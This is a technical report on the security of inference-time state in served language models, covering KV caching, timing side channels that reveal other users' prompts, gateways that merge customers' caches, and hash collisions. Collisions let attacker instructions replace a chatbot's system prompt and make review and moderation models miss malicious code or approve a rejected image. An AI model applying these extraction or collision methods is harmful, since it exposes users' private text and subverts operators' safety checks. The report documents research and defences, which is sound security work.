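# Tampering with and monitoring inference-time state in deployed language models

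## What a language model stores while it answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Most people use one by sending a request over the internet to a company's servers, which run the model and return its answer. The servers' memory holds two kinds of data. The weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, stay the same from one request to the next. Everything else the model computes and holds while it processes a request is its inference-time state, which differs with every text.

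This state matters for security because it depends on what people have typed and determines what the model writes next. If it leaks, a stranger may learn what somebody asked. If a fault or an attacker changes it, the answer can change even though the prompt and the weights stay the same. The company running the model can also read the state as the model works to look for signs of misuse.

The state takes up a lot of memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 13 billion weights on a graphics processor (GPU) with 40 GB of memory. The weights took up about 65% of that memory, the stored context of current requests took up close to 30%, and everything else took up the small remainder. Texts have grown longer since then, and *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts the stored context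 of long conversations and documents at tens of gigabytes per session.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant for its customers. Each request is 10,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The request starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions from the insurer, followed by the customer's policy and then the customer's question. A program called a serving engine receives requests, schedules them and manages the model's memory. This report often refers to two open-source engines, vLLM, which Kwon and colleagues built, and SGLang.

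The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a new vector for every token, called an activation. In Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Kwon and colleagues call activations "ephemeral" because they exist only while the model is evaluating a step. A monitor such as an activation probe (a small classifier that scores activations for some property, such as harmful content) therefore has to read or copy them as they appear. An operator who adds a steering vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour also has to do so during that step.

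Within a layer, tokens influence one another through a mechanism called attention. From the vector $x_i$ of the token at position $i$, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three weight matrices:

$$q_i = W_q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_k x_i, \qquad v_i = W_v x_i$$

It then compares the query with the key of every token up to that position, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

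$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Each layer of a real model has several units, called heads, that make these comparisons in parallel, each with its own shorter vectors.

Attention is the only operation in a layer that lets earlier text affect later text, because the other operations process each token separately. Anyone who alters the keys and values of earlier tokens therefore changes what the model draws from those tokens.

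The sums also include only positions up to $i$. A token's key and value never change when later text arrives, so they are worth keeping. They do depend on all earlier tokens, because each layer works on vectors that previous layers have already mixed. The word "water" therefore has different keys and values in a clause on burst pipes and in a clause on flooding. The KV cache is the collection of stored keys and values for all tokens so far.

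### Prefill and decode

The engine handles the insurer's request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all 10,000 prompt tokens in parallel, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. The customer sees nothing on the screen during this phase, and the delay is called the time to first token.

In the second phase, decode, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it computes one query, key and value per head, adds the key and value to the cache, and reads the whole cache to compute attention. Without the cache, it would have to recompute the keys and values of all 10,000 earlier tokens at every step.

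Prefill is limited by the speed of arithmetic, and decode by the speed at which numbers move from memory to the processor. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), an NVIDIA H100 GPU can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but decoding a single request with 16-bit weights needs only about one operation per byte. Engines narrow this gap by processing many requests together, so that they read the weights once for the whole batch. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache traffic, because each request has its own cache, and as texts get longer this traffic overtakes the weight traffic. Nearly everything engines do with the cache is a response to this pressure on memory.

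### The size of the cache

The size follows from the architecture of the model:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

For each token, Llama-3-8B stores one key and one value in each of the 8 KV heads in each of its 32 layers. The head dimension is 128, so each key or value contains 128 numbers, normally stored in 16 bits (2 bytes) each. That gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. The insurer's 10,000-token request takes about 1.3 GB.

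The cache's size depends heavily on the number of KV heads. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) does the same calculation for Vicuna-7B, an older model of similar size with 32 KV heads, and gets a result four times as large. Llama-3-8B also has 32 query heads, but each group of four shares one key and one value. Other designs save more. DeepSeek-V2 stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per layer in place of separate keys and values. Some newer models use full attention in only a few of their layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, according to *Minima-KV* (2026), 16 of the 64 layers have a growing cache, while the others keep a fixed-size state for each text, which the formula leaves out.

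| Model | Layers with a KV cache | KV heads × dimension | Bytes per token (16-bit) | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32 | 32 × 128 | 524,288 | 5.2 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 8 × 128 | 327,680 | 3.3 GB |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 8 × 128 | 131,072 | 1.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60 | one vector of 576 | 69,120 | 0.7 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 64 | 4 × 256 | 65,536 | 0.7 GB |

These designs reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the text and is much larger than the text itself. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) estimates the storage needed to keep the KV cache of everything one person exchanges with a personal assistant, at 30,000 tokens a day. For most of the models it considers, a year of cache would take up between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes, compared with about 49 megabytes for the same year of plain text.

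### Why engines split the cache into blocks

The length of an answer is unknown until it is finished, so early engines reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest text the model allowed. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the memory set aside for the KV cache held the state of actual tokens. The rest was reserved space that might never fill, or unusable gaps between reservations.

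PagedAttention reduces this waste by managing the cache much as an operating system manages memory. The engine divides the cache into blocks that each hold the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens, typically 16. Blocks can lie anywhere in memory, and a table for each request lists its blocks in order. The engine assigns a new block only when the last one is full, so the only wasted space is the unfilled part of each request's last block. In tests on several models, this raised throughput two to four times over the leading systems of the time, at the same latency.

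For Llama-3-8B, a 16-token block takes up about 2.1 MB, and the insurer's request needs 625 of them. The 16-token size is a convention, and some systems use larger blocks. Meta's engineers report on the PyTorch blog that they chose blocks of 128 or 256 tokens for their own servers because copying many small blocks between a machine's main memory and its GPU was slow.

Blocks also let requests share memory. If two requests need the same keys and values, both tables can point to the same block, so the engine stores only one copy.

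### Prefix caching and cache keys

Every request from the insurer's customers begins with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. Keys and values depend only on the tokens up to their own position, so they are the same for every customer at the first 2,000 positions. The engine can therefore compute them once and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token for a prompt with a 2,119-token prefix that the engine had not seen before, and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was in the cache. On Meta's servers, between 40% and 50% of lookups find something to reuse. NVIDIA's engine also reuses blocks across requests by default, according to the company's *KV Cache System* guide.

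Kfir and Kfir specify when reusing stored computation leaves the result unchanged. The stored stretch must match the input token for token from the beginning, and it must have been computed with the same weights, position numbers and rules about which token may attend to which. Under exact arithmetic, the result is then identical to that of a fresh prefill. Real hardware rounds slightly differently depending on what else it is processing, so they propose measuring whether the results match within a tolerance.

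An engine needs a quick way to decide that these conditions hold, and it uses a cache key, an identifier for each stored block. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation explains the usual construction. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint, and two different inputs practically never share one. The engine hashes each block's tokens together with the fingerprint of the block before it. With blocks of $B$ tokens,

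$$h_0 = H(\text{tokens } 0 \ldots B-1), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{ tokens } jB \ldots (j+1)B-1)$$

Each fingerprint includes the previous one, so it identifies the whole text up to that point. Suppose the sentence "the excess is 200 euros" fills a block in two different policies. The two blocks contain the same tokens but have different fingerprints, because the text before them differs. This is correct, since their stored vectors differ too.

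vLLM adds other values to the hash where they matter. One identifies the adapter, if there is one (an adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for some task). Another is a fingerprint of any image in the prompt. A third is the cache salt, an optional value that the sender of a request can supply. The salt enters the first block's hash and so changes every later key in the chain, with the effect that only requests carrying the same salt share state.

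To find a shared prefix, the engine hashes the new prompt block by block from the start and looks up each hash until one is missing. It stores only full blocks, so it rounds the match down to a whole number of blocks. In vLLM's worked example, blocks hold four tokens, and a new 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. The engine reuses two blocks, or eight tokens, and recomputes the rest, because only two of the third block's four tokens match. SGLang organises the cache as a tree of token sequences and follows the branches as far as the prompt matches, so its matches can end at finer steps than whole 16-token blocks.

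A customer's state can outlive the customer's request, which matters for security. When a request ends and no other request is using its blocks, vLLM puts them in a queue of free blocks without erasing them. Their contents can be reused until the engine needs the space, and it takes the least recently used blocks first. The state can remain for seconds or much longer, depending on how busy the machine is.

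vLLM computes a block's key by hashing the tokens and the added values, not the stored vectors. The key therefore identifies which text the block is for, but it can't show whether the numbers in the block are still the ones the model computed. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, by default. Its documentation warns that the faster non-cryptographic alternatives are more likely to give two texts the same key, which could leak private information between customers.

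### Beyond the GPU

GPU memory is scarce, and an engine that runs out of it has to either discard blocks and recompute them when a conversation resumes, or move them to cheaper storage. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM moves them. It copies blocks to the host machine's main memory, which immediately frees the GPU space. From there it can write them to a file system or cloud object storage, or make them available to other machines. When a request needs a block no longer on the GPU, the engine checks main memory, then each further tier in a set order, and loads the block back by the same route.

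The benchmark ran up to 64 requests at a time. GPU memory alone could serve about 64 ongoing conversations. Main memory maintained performance up to 128 conversations, and beyond that the disk tier gave more than twice the throughput of the alternatives.

Each block or group of blocks becomes a file on disk, named by its hash. vLLM's *KV Offloading Usage Guide* notes that all copies of the engine start their hash chains from the same default value, so the same text gets the same file name in every copy. Servers that use the same directory, model and settings therefore share cached state without further configuration. By default, vLLM writes out only the prompt's blocks, not the answer's, so the store accumulates what customers sent. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that such a store outlives the servers that write to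 it, so state can pass from one server to another across restarts and software updates.

Cached state also moves between machines in the middle of a request. Large operators run prefill and decode on separate machines because the two make different demands on hardware. At Meta, a prefill host processes the prompt and streams the resulting KV cache over the network to a decode host, which inserts it into its own blocks and continues. *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* (Lucchesi and Hu, 2026) describes the equivalent in vLLM, where the decode machine pulls the blocks directly from the prefill machine's memory. Serving systems therefore routinely write keys and values computed elsewhere into a running model's cache.

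### Who can reach the state

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality from integrity. For inference-time state, confidentiality means that unauthorized people cannot learn the text from which the vectors were computed, and integrity means that the model uses the state it would itself have computed for the current request. Which of the two an attacker can threaten depends mostly on the attacker's access.

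An ordinary API customer has the least access. Addagada describes an attacker who can send any request and time the answers to the millisecond, but cannot read GPU memory or the operating system's memory, send requests in someone else's name or observe how long other people's answers take. Such an attacker can still threaten confidentiality, because a fast first token can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) distinguishes this case from the much stronger assumption that an attacker holds the stored keys and values themselves. Customers can seldom threaten integrity, because exact prefix matching gives them only the state that belongs to their own tokens. Some engines, however, reuse cached pieces regardless of position, and *HijackKV* (2026) shows that an attacker without system-level privileges can exploit this to take over a model's output.

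Someone who shares the hardware or the cache store has closer access. This could be another tenant (another customer on the same system) whose software runs on the same machine, or another server connected to the same storage. With permission to read the store, they can threaten confidentiality directly, without relying on timing. If they can also write to it, they threaten integrity, since other servers will load whatever is stored under the matching key. Song and colleagues add that integrity can fail even without an attacker, when servers with different configurations trust the same keys. Access to the network between machines belongs at this level too. vLLM's *Security* guide describes all traffic between its machines, including KV cache transfers, as "insecure by default" and tells operators to keep it on an isolated network.

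The operator of the service can read and write the running model's memory, and so can threaten both confidentiality and integrity without needing an exploit. Operators also use this access for legitimate purposes, such as activation probes and steering vectors. An intruder who gains the operator's rights can do the same things, and the customer would have difficulty noticing because they see only the returned text.

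The boundaries between these levels depend on how the server is configured. vLLM's optional access key protects the functions meant for customers but leaves several administrative ones open to anyone who can reach the server, including one that replaces the model's weights. The guide therefore recommends putting the server behind a gateway that allows only the intended functions. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* advisory describes a flaw in one of vLLM's components for transferring the KV cache. An attacker on the network could use it to run their own code on the server, which would give an outsider an operator's access. Red Hat rated the impact as reduced because the flaw affected only an unusual setup in which the transfer service was exposed to a public network.

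## Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

A cache hit lets the engine skip part of the prefill, so the first token arrives sooner than after a miss. Where customers share a cache, one customer can use this difference to infer what another has recently sent. Security researchers call this kind of unintended signal a side channel.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the difference for a model with 7 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Processing one new token takes about two operations per weight, and the GPU performs 312 trillion operations a second. If the token is already in the cache, the GPU only has to fetch 524,288 bytes from memory, at 1.5 terabytes a second:

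$$t_{\text{miss}} \approx \frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^9}{312 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.045 \text{ ms}, \qquad t_{\text{hit}} \approx \frac{524{,}288}{1.5 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.00035 \text{ ms}$$

The cache hit is more than a hundred times faster, but the 0.045 milliseconds it saves per token is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in internet delays. Over the 2,000 tokens of the insurer's instructions, the saving grows to about 90 milliseconds, which an outsider can measure. An outsider can therefore detect a long match fairly easily, but would find it very hard to tell that a match has grown by one token.

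In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that longer shared prefixes and larger models widened the timing gap between cache hits and misses, while faster GPUs narrowed it. The gap nearly disappeared on a busy server because queueing time far exceeded the time saved on prefill.

A cache hit doesn't reveal who sent the matching text, and it can occur only until the engine reuses the memory. The observer must also already have the text, starting from the first token. A rival with a leaked copy of the insurer's instructions could still confirm that they are genuine and in use. Song and colleagues describe a law firm whose document tool could disclose that the firm is working on a particular merger.

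### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services leak in this way. In September and early October 2024, they audited 17 providers, acting as both victim and attacker. Their prompts were 5,000 random letters long, so almost certainly no one else had sent the same one.

For each service they collected two sets of 250 response times. One set came from fresh random prompts, which had to miss the cache. The other came from prompts that shared their first 95% with a prompt the victim account had just sent, which would hit the cache if the two accounts shared one. Without shared caching, both sets come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks this by comparing, for every time $t$, the share of responses in each set that had arrived by then:

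$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

The test computes a p-value from $D$, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no caching. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the p-value was below one in 100 million, and they lowered this limit further when they ran several tests on one service. For samples of this size, the p-value is roughly $e^{-250D^2}$, so $D$ had to reach about 0.27. This means that at some cut-off time, the share of possible hits that had arrived had to exceed the share of certain misses that had arrived by about 27 percentage points.

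To find out who shares a cache, they changed the relation between the two accounts:

- For per-user caching, the victim and the attacker were the same user.
- For per-organisation caching, they were two users in one organisation, meaning a group such as a company that shares billing and membership.
- For global caching, they belonged to different organisations, or were simply different users where a service had no organisations.

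They moved to a wider level only after finding caching at the narrower one.

The audit detected caching at eight providers and global sharing at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the global sharing affected text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns texts into vectors for uses such as search. For its chat model GPT-4o mini, OpenAI shared caches only within an organisation, as did Anthropic for Claude 3 Haiku. These results matched both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the test correctly identifies the level of sharing.

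The timing test is weaker evidence where it found no caching. DeepSeek openly cached prompts and reported how many tokens came from the cache, yet its response times showed no significant difference. (The reported counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.) Some of the other services where the test found no caching may have cached prompts too.

A single response time was informative but far from conclusive evidence of a cache hit. Gu and colleagues scored how well individual times separated hits from misses, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score was around 0.8 for most services, and it fell towards 0.5 as prompts, or the matching part of them, became short. Audits of the chat models cost at most $8.44 per test.

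Gu and colleagues also concluded from the timing that tokens in OpenAI's embedding model attend only to earlier tokens, a detail OpenAI had not published. The model gave cache hits on prompts with the same beginning but different endings. Prefix caching can't work in a model whose tokens also attend to later ones, because changing the ending changes all the stored state. Separate caches for each user would not hide this detail, since users can run the test on their own prompts.

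They reported their results to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, such as ending global sharing or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper appeared. A later test suggests the fixes held at least in part. In late 2025, Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, sent prompts from separate accounts directly to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, which had been one of the seven, and found no sharing between accounts at any of them.

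### Recovering text the observer doesn't have

All of this concerns texts the observer already holds. Gu and colleagues also looked into extracting unknown prompts token by token, and could not make it practical. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ends the match for good. Repeating a measurement is no simple cure either, because the observer's own request enters the cache and may cause the next hit. (Fahey credits them with showing that such extraction is feasible across major providers, which is more than they claimed.)

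Two laboratory studies got further, under easier conditions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented one of them, *I Know What You Asked*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They ran Llama-2-13B on a single A100 GPU with SGLang, whose scheduler moved requests with the longest cached match to the front of the queue. The order of the answers therefore showed which request had the longest match, even if it was longer by only one token. This gave a clear yes or no without measuring milliseconds.

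The observer in this study is an ordinary user who knows the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the engine's default scheduling rules. Wu and colleagues varied what else the observer knew, using three sets of prompts:

| What the observer already knows | What they try to recover | Prompts recovered at least in part | Share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |
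| The template | The user's entries | 99% | 99% |
| The user's entries and the answer | The template | 98% | 91% |

The first success rate overstates how well the attack worked, since it counts partial recoveries. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace, the attack with no prior knowledge recovered 56 completely and 102 in part, and failed on 22. It also needed many requests, between about 1,500 and 4,800 per prompt on average, depending on the set.

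The attack is more worrying when the attacker knows the prompt template, because many users of the same application share one. In one example, 60 requests were enough to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height from a diet-planning prompt.

These figures come from runs with only one simulated victim. In a separate test, the length of the recovered text held steady up to about 200 light users and then dropped, as their requests pushed the victim's state out of memory. When Wu and colleagues switched to Llama-3-8B, they fully recovered all 153 prompts in one set, because that model's cache is much smaller per token and the victim's state stayed in memory longer. They didn't test the attack on a public cloud service, where the observer's request might land on a different GPU from the victim's.

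Song and colleagues' Early Bird study used actual response times, also on SGLang but over a local network. The target was a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer places before every conversation. The observer could send requests to the chatbot and directly to the model behind it, and used the same tokenizer as the model. The observer also had a large collection of similar system prompts, drawn from a set of more than 350,000, for training a model to predict likely next words.

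With one measurement, the observer recognised 88% of one-token hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. Combining ten measurements improved these rates to 99% and 0.3%. In the full attack, Song and colleagues report 89% accuracy in recovering tokens, at about 111 requests per recovered token. In the more successful half of 200 prompts, they recovered 11.6 tokens on average and at most 81; the 89% is not the share of a typical prompt that they recovered. The main limit was the quality of the guesses, since the timing signal was already good enough.

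In a second experiment, which did not require guessing words, Song and colleagues built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial API and checked which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded. They were right 89% of the time, with 5% false alarms. The documents were about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, which may explain why Song and colleagues saw a clear delay at DeepSeek while Gu and colleagues, using 5,000 tokens, saw none. I find this the most realistic of the laboratory results, though it was only loosely a laboratory experiment.

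 The summariser sent every user's documents under one DeepSeek account, so DeepSeek's separation of accounts did nothing to keep its users apart.

Song and colleagues found a related leak in semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them for questions with a similar meaning. An observer who knew the general form of a request could test whether someone had sent one linking a given name to a given illness. The researchers detected 81.4% of such requests with one attempt and 95.4% with five, with average false positive rates of about 5%.

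### What providers keep separate now

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, collected the rules that the largest providers documented in August 2026:

| Service | When it caches a prompt | Who shares the cache |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automatically, if the prompt is eligible | One organisation |
| Anthropic, directly and on two partner platforms | When the request asks for it | One workspace (a subdivision of an organisation) |
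| Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | When the request asks for it | One organisation |
| Google Gemini | Automatically, or when the customer creates a cache | One project |

OpenAI also lets organisations divide their work into projects, but the projects don't have separate caches. Its API accepts a cache key with each request, but Fahey explains that the key only influences which server handles the request, so two users with different keys can still end up on the same server and share state.

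These rules protect organisations from one another, but not the users of a single application, because the provider receives all their requests from the same organisation. How much this matters depends on how the application builds its prompts. The insurer's assistant is fairly safe by accident, because each request contains the customer's own policy before the question, and the cache match ends where two policies differ. An application that puts an uploaded document straight after its shared instructions doesn't have this protection.

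Separation between accounts isn't universal either. Sun and colleagues directly tested three unnamed providers. At one provider, two teams that used the same conversation identifier appeared to share cached state. The researchers didn't vary the identifier, so they report its link to the sharing as an association, not a proven cause.

### Gateways that merge customers

Many developers reach models through a gateway, a service that offers models from several providers behind one account and one bill. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports more than 10 million users. A gateway checks each customer's key but often forwards the request under its own key. When it does, the provider puts unrelated customers in the same cache even though it applies its isolation rule correctly.

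Fahey demonstrated this on OpenRouter between November and December 2025. The three providers that had kept accounts separate when he sent them requests directly all showed some sharing through OpenRouter. Groq's reported counts showed cross-account hits throughout, while the evidence for Fireworks came from timing. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the cache. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged it and asked to see his code, but didn't respond after he sent an invitation.

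Switching to customers' own keys changes several things at once, including the route a request takes, so this comparison couldn't show exactly where the customers merged. To find out, Sun and colleagues traced requests through the gateways using the cached-token counts that providers report for billing, which are far more precise than timing. In their set of 380 response times, cache hits and misses were almost indistinguishable.

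The basic test used two accounts, A and B. A sent a fresh random prompt, B sent the same prompt, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated one. If B's copy showed cached tokens and the unrelated prompt showed none, B had read state that A created. A's repeat confirmed that the cache was working, so a broken cache wouldn't be mistaken for isolation between accounts.

In tests with two customers behind one provider key, five open-source gateways (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API) all exposed cached state between the customers, both with OpenAI and with Anthropic. None tied a customer to a particular provider key by default. Buying more keys doesn't solve this, because three of the five choose a key anew for each request and so spread each customer's prompts across more caches over time.

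They examined 28 closed models that were popular on OpenRouter during a week in late July 2026. Twelve, which carried 33.7% of the traffic to the models in the sample, had at least one route on which one account could read another's cached state. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, eleven gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. The traffic figure measures the popularity of the affected models, not the share of requests that leaked, since other routes to the same model may behave differently.

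Further tests traced the fault to the identity the provider finally receives. If a request passes through two gateways and the second replaces the customer's identity with its own, any separation the first made between customers is lost. Within Sub2API, the component for one provider preserved the customer's identity while another component forwarded a shared one, so a customer can't judge the risk from the gateway's name alone.

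The number of workspaces or organisations a customer can get also limits what careful configuration can achieve. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and an OpenAI customer must ask OpenAI for an additional organisation. A gateway with 1,000 customers and 100 workspaces must put an average of ten customers in each, however well it manages its keys.

Sun and colleagues also recovered a short unknown text through a production gateway, using their own accounts. The text was eight words long, each word was one of four known options, and it followed a long passage the observer already had. They identified all eight words using 258 requests, including controls. The text held 16 bits of information, far less than a typical password. Sun and colleagues calculate that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 options for each word, and they found no stable setting for extracting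 arbitrary text. Still, their recovery of the eight words shows that extraction through a commercial service is possible in favourable conditions, which Gu and colleagues had left open.

### Defences and their price

The surest defence is a separate cache for each customer. Gu and colleagues recommended this and expected little loss from it, because different users seldom send prompts with the same long beginning. That is less true now that coding agents place thousands of tokens of identical instructions before each user's request. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests behind the public instructions of five agents and estimated that complete separation would cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. Anthropic also excludes cached tokens from its input-token limit, so a gateway that loses cache hits can serve fewer requests through Anthropic.

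Cache salts achieve the same separation inside one engine if each customer has a different salt, but they can fail when several engines share an external store. The separation also depends on who chooses the value. In local tests where customers chose their own labels, Sun and colleagues found that four of five gateways kept customers apart when they labeled themselves honestly, while the fifth discarded the label. A customer who copied another's label regained access to the shared state.

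In August 2026 they proposed that the gateway compute the label itself, from the identity it has already verified:

$$n_d = \text{Trunc}_{128}\big(\text{HMAC}_K(d, m, v, \varphi)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the customer, $m$ the model, $v$ the provider and $\varphi$ the version of the gateway's policy. HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key $K$, so customers can't forge a label. The gateway keeps the first 128 bits of the hash, and even with ten million customers, the chance that any two receive the same label is below one in $10^{24}$.

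In a trial with OpenAI's API, customers could read state shared with other customers in all three runs without this label and in none of the three runs with it. With the label, each customer still got cache hits on their own prompts. But OpenAI documents the field that carried the label as a routing aid and could change how it works. No provider in the study offered API customers a label that it guaranteed to enforce.

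Much of the cost comes from recomputing text that isn't secret, so a gateway can share the public instructions and add the customer's label only where private text begins. In the same replay, this raised the modelled cost by 1.7% to 2.5% over full sharing and exposed no private tokens. The method depends on the operator marking the boundary correctly, because the cache will share a customer's name if it is included in the part marked public.

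Other defences decide what to share while the system runs. *CacheSolidarity*, called PrefixWall in earlier versions, records who created each piece of cached state, flags prefixes that several users reuse suspiciously, and stops further reuse of them. It turns this protection on only when hits and misses are distinguishable. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate per-user caches. *CachePrune* withholds sensitive tokens and shares the rest. Sun and colleagues caution that such schemes are only as reliable as their detection, and that the first probe may come before the system has flagged anything.

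An operator can also keep the cache shared but weaken the signal. Song and colleagues simulated an engine that shares state only in units of several tokens, which forces an observer to guess several at once. With four-token units, the proportion of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, and the number of requests per token roughly doubled. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and it does little against someone who already has the full text.

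Delaying cache hits until they look like misses would remove the timing signal. The provider would still save computation, but customers would lose the faster answers. Delaying hits also wouldn't change the reported token counts, which were the signal in the gateway tests. A provider that stopped reporting those counts would also have to change its prices, because the discount on cached tokens reveals cache hits on the bill.

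## Cached state reused for the wrong request

If two different requests produce the same cache key, the model continues from text the user never sent, and the engine reports no error. This can happen even if nobody has broken into the server or altered its memory.

### Keys that collide

Engines compute a cache key in two steps. They turn the input into a string of bytes, which programmers call serialization, and then hash the bytes. Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, write the key as

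$$k = H(S(d, m), \text{id})$$

Here $d$ is the input, $m$ is its metadata (such as an image's width and height), $S$ is the serialization, $H$ is the hash function and $\text{id}$ is an optional customer identifier. The key is reliable only if $S$ keeps everything that distinguishes one input from another and $H$ practically never gives two different inputs the same result. Customers who must not share state also need different identifiers.

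The study covered ten open-source programs. Three of them (GPTCache, ModelCache and LangChain) store finished answers. The other seven run models or manage the servers that do, and most of those used hash functions designed for speed:

| Engine | How it identified a prefix | Could prefixes collide? | Response to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Random starting value, then SHA-256 as an option |
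| AIBrix | xxHash | Yes | Random starting value |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Confirmed the flaw |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | Confirmed the flaw |
| TGI | xxHash | Yes | None reported |
| TensorRT-LLM | A hash similar to FNV | No | Adopted the proposed serialization for images |
| SGLang | A tree of the tokens themselves | No | Confirmed a flaw in its image cache |

A fast hash spreads ordinary inputs evenly, but someone who knows the function can search for two inputs that produce the same hash. For vLLM 0.6.4, the search took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05.

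Wu, Ying and colleagues then tested what a collision could do, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own server. In one test, colliding state replaced part of a chatbot's system prompt, and the model followed the attacker's instructions when it answered later users. The prompt copied the structure of the one xAI has published for Grok, but the researchers didn't attack Grok itself. In another test, a model reviewed code for security problems. It reported a malicious software package the first time it processed the file, but missed the package when a harmless file with the same key was already in the cache, because it used the harmless file's state instead.

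They also made a block of malicious code collide with an earlier, harmless block in the same file. The engine loaded the earlier block's state a second time, so the model never processed the malicious block. Separate caches for each customer wouldn't prevent this, since both blocks arrive in one request.

When vLLM serialized an image for hashing, it included the pixel values but not the width and height. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-43* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that an image of 30 by 100 pixels could therefore have the same key as one of 100 by 30. In the NDSS study, a moderation model correctly rejected a photo of a dog, but accepted it after approving a distorted image with the same key. vLLM fixed this in version 0.9.0. Audio was much less exposed because vLLM loads a recording as a single row of numbers, with no width or height to omit.

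To change other people's answers, attackers must know the text they want to replace, share a cache with the victims, and get their version into the cache before the genuine one. That last step is difficult for a popular prompt because constant use keeps the genuine version in the cache. Wu, Ying and colleagues assumed that attackers could send unlimited requests, which a commercial service would probably not allow. They couldn't examine closed services such as OpenAI's, whose hash functions are unknown.

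### How vLLM repaired its keys

vLLM had published an advisory on its prefix cache in February 2025, under the number CVE-2025-25183. It traces the problem to a change in the programming language Python. vLLM used Python's built-in hash, which gave a special empty value, `None`, a result that differed from one run to the next. From Python 3.12 onwards the result was always the same, which made vLLM's keys predictable. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the US government's record of the flaw, someone who knew which prompts were in use could deliberately fill the cache with a colliding one.

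The full advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), estimates that an accidental collision would occur about once in a trillion requests. It assumes a cache of 50,000 prompts with an average of 300 tokens. In 16-token blocks, that makes about 19 blocks per prompt and 940,000 stored keys, and the hash has $2^{64}$ possible values:

$$\frac{2^{64}}{19 \times 940{,}000} \approx 10^{12}$$

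Accidents are therefore a negligible risk. But the estimate assumes that keys are effectively random, and they are not if someone can calculate them in advance.

The advisory rates the flaw 2.6 out of 10, on the grounds that an attack would be complicated, do little damage to integrity and reveal nothing confidential. That rating looks low given what the NDSS study later achieved with half an hour of computing, although only an attacker who knows the victim's prompt and shares a cache with them could attempt it. In the vLLM forum thread *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a user also disagreed about confidentiality, pointing out that a collision could leak one person's context to another.

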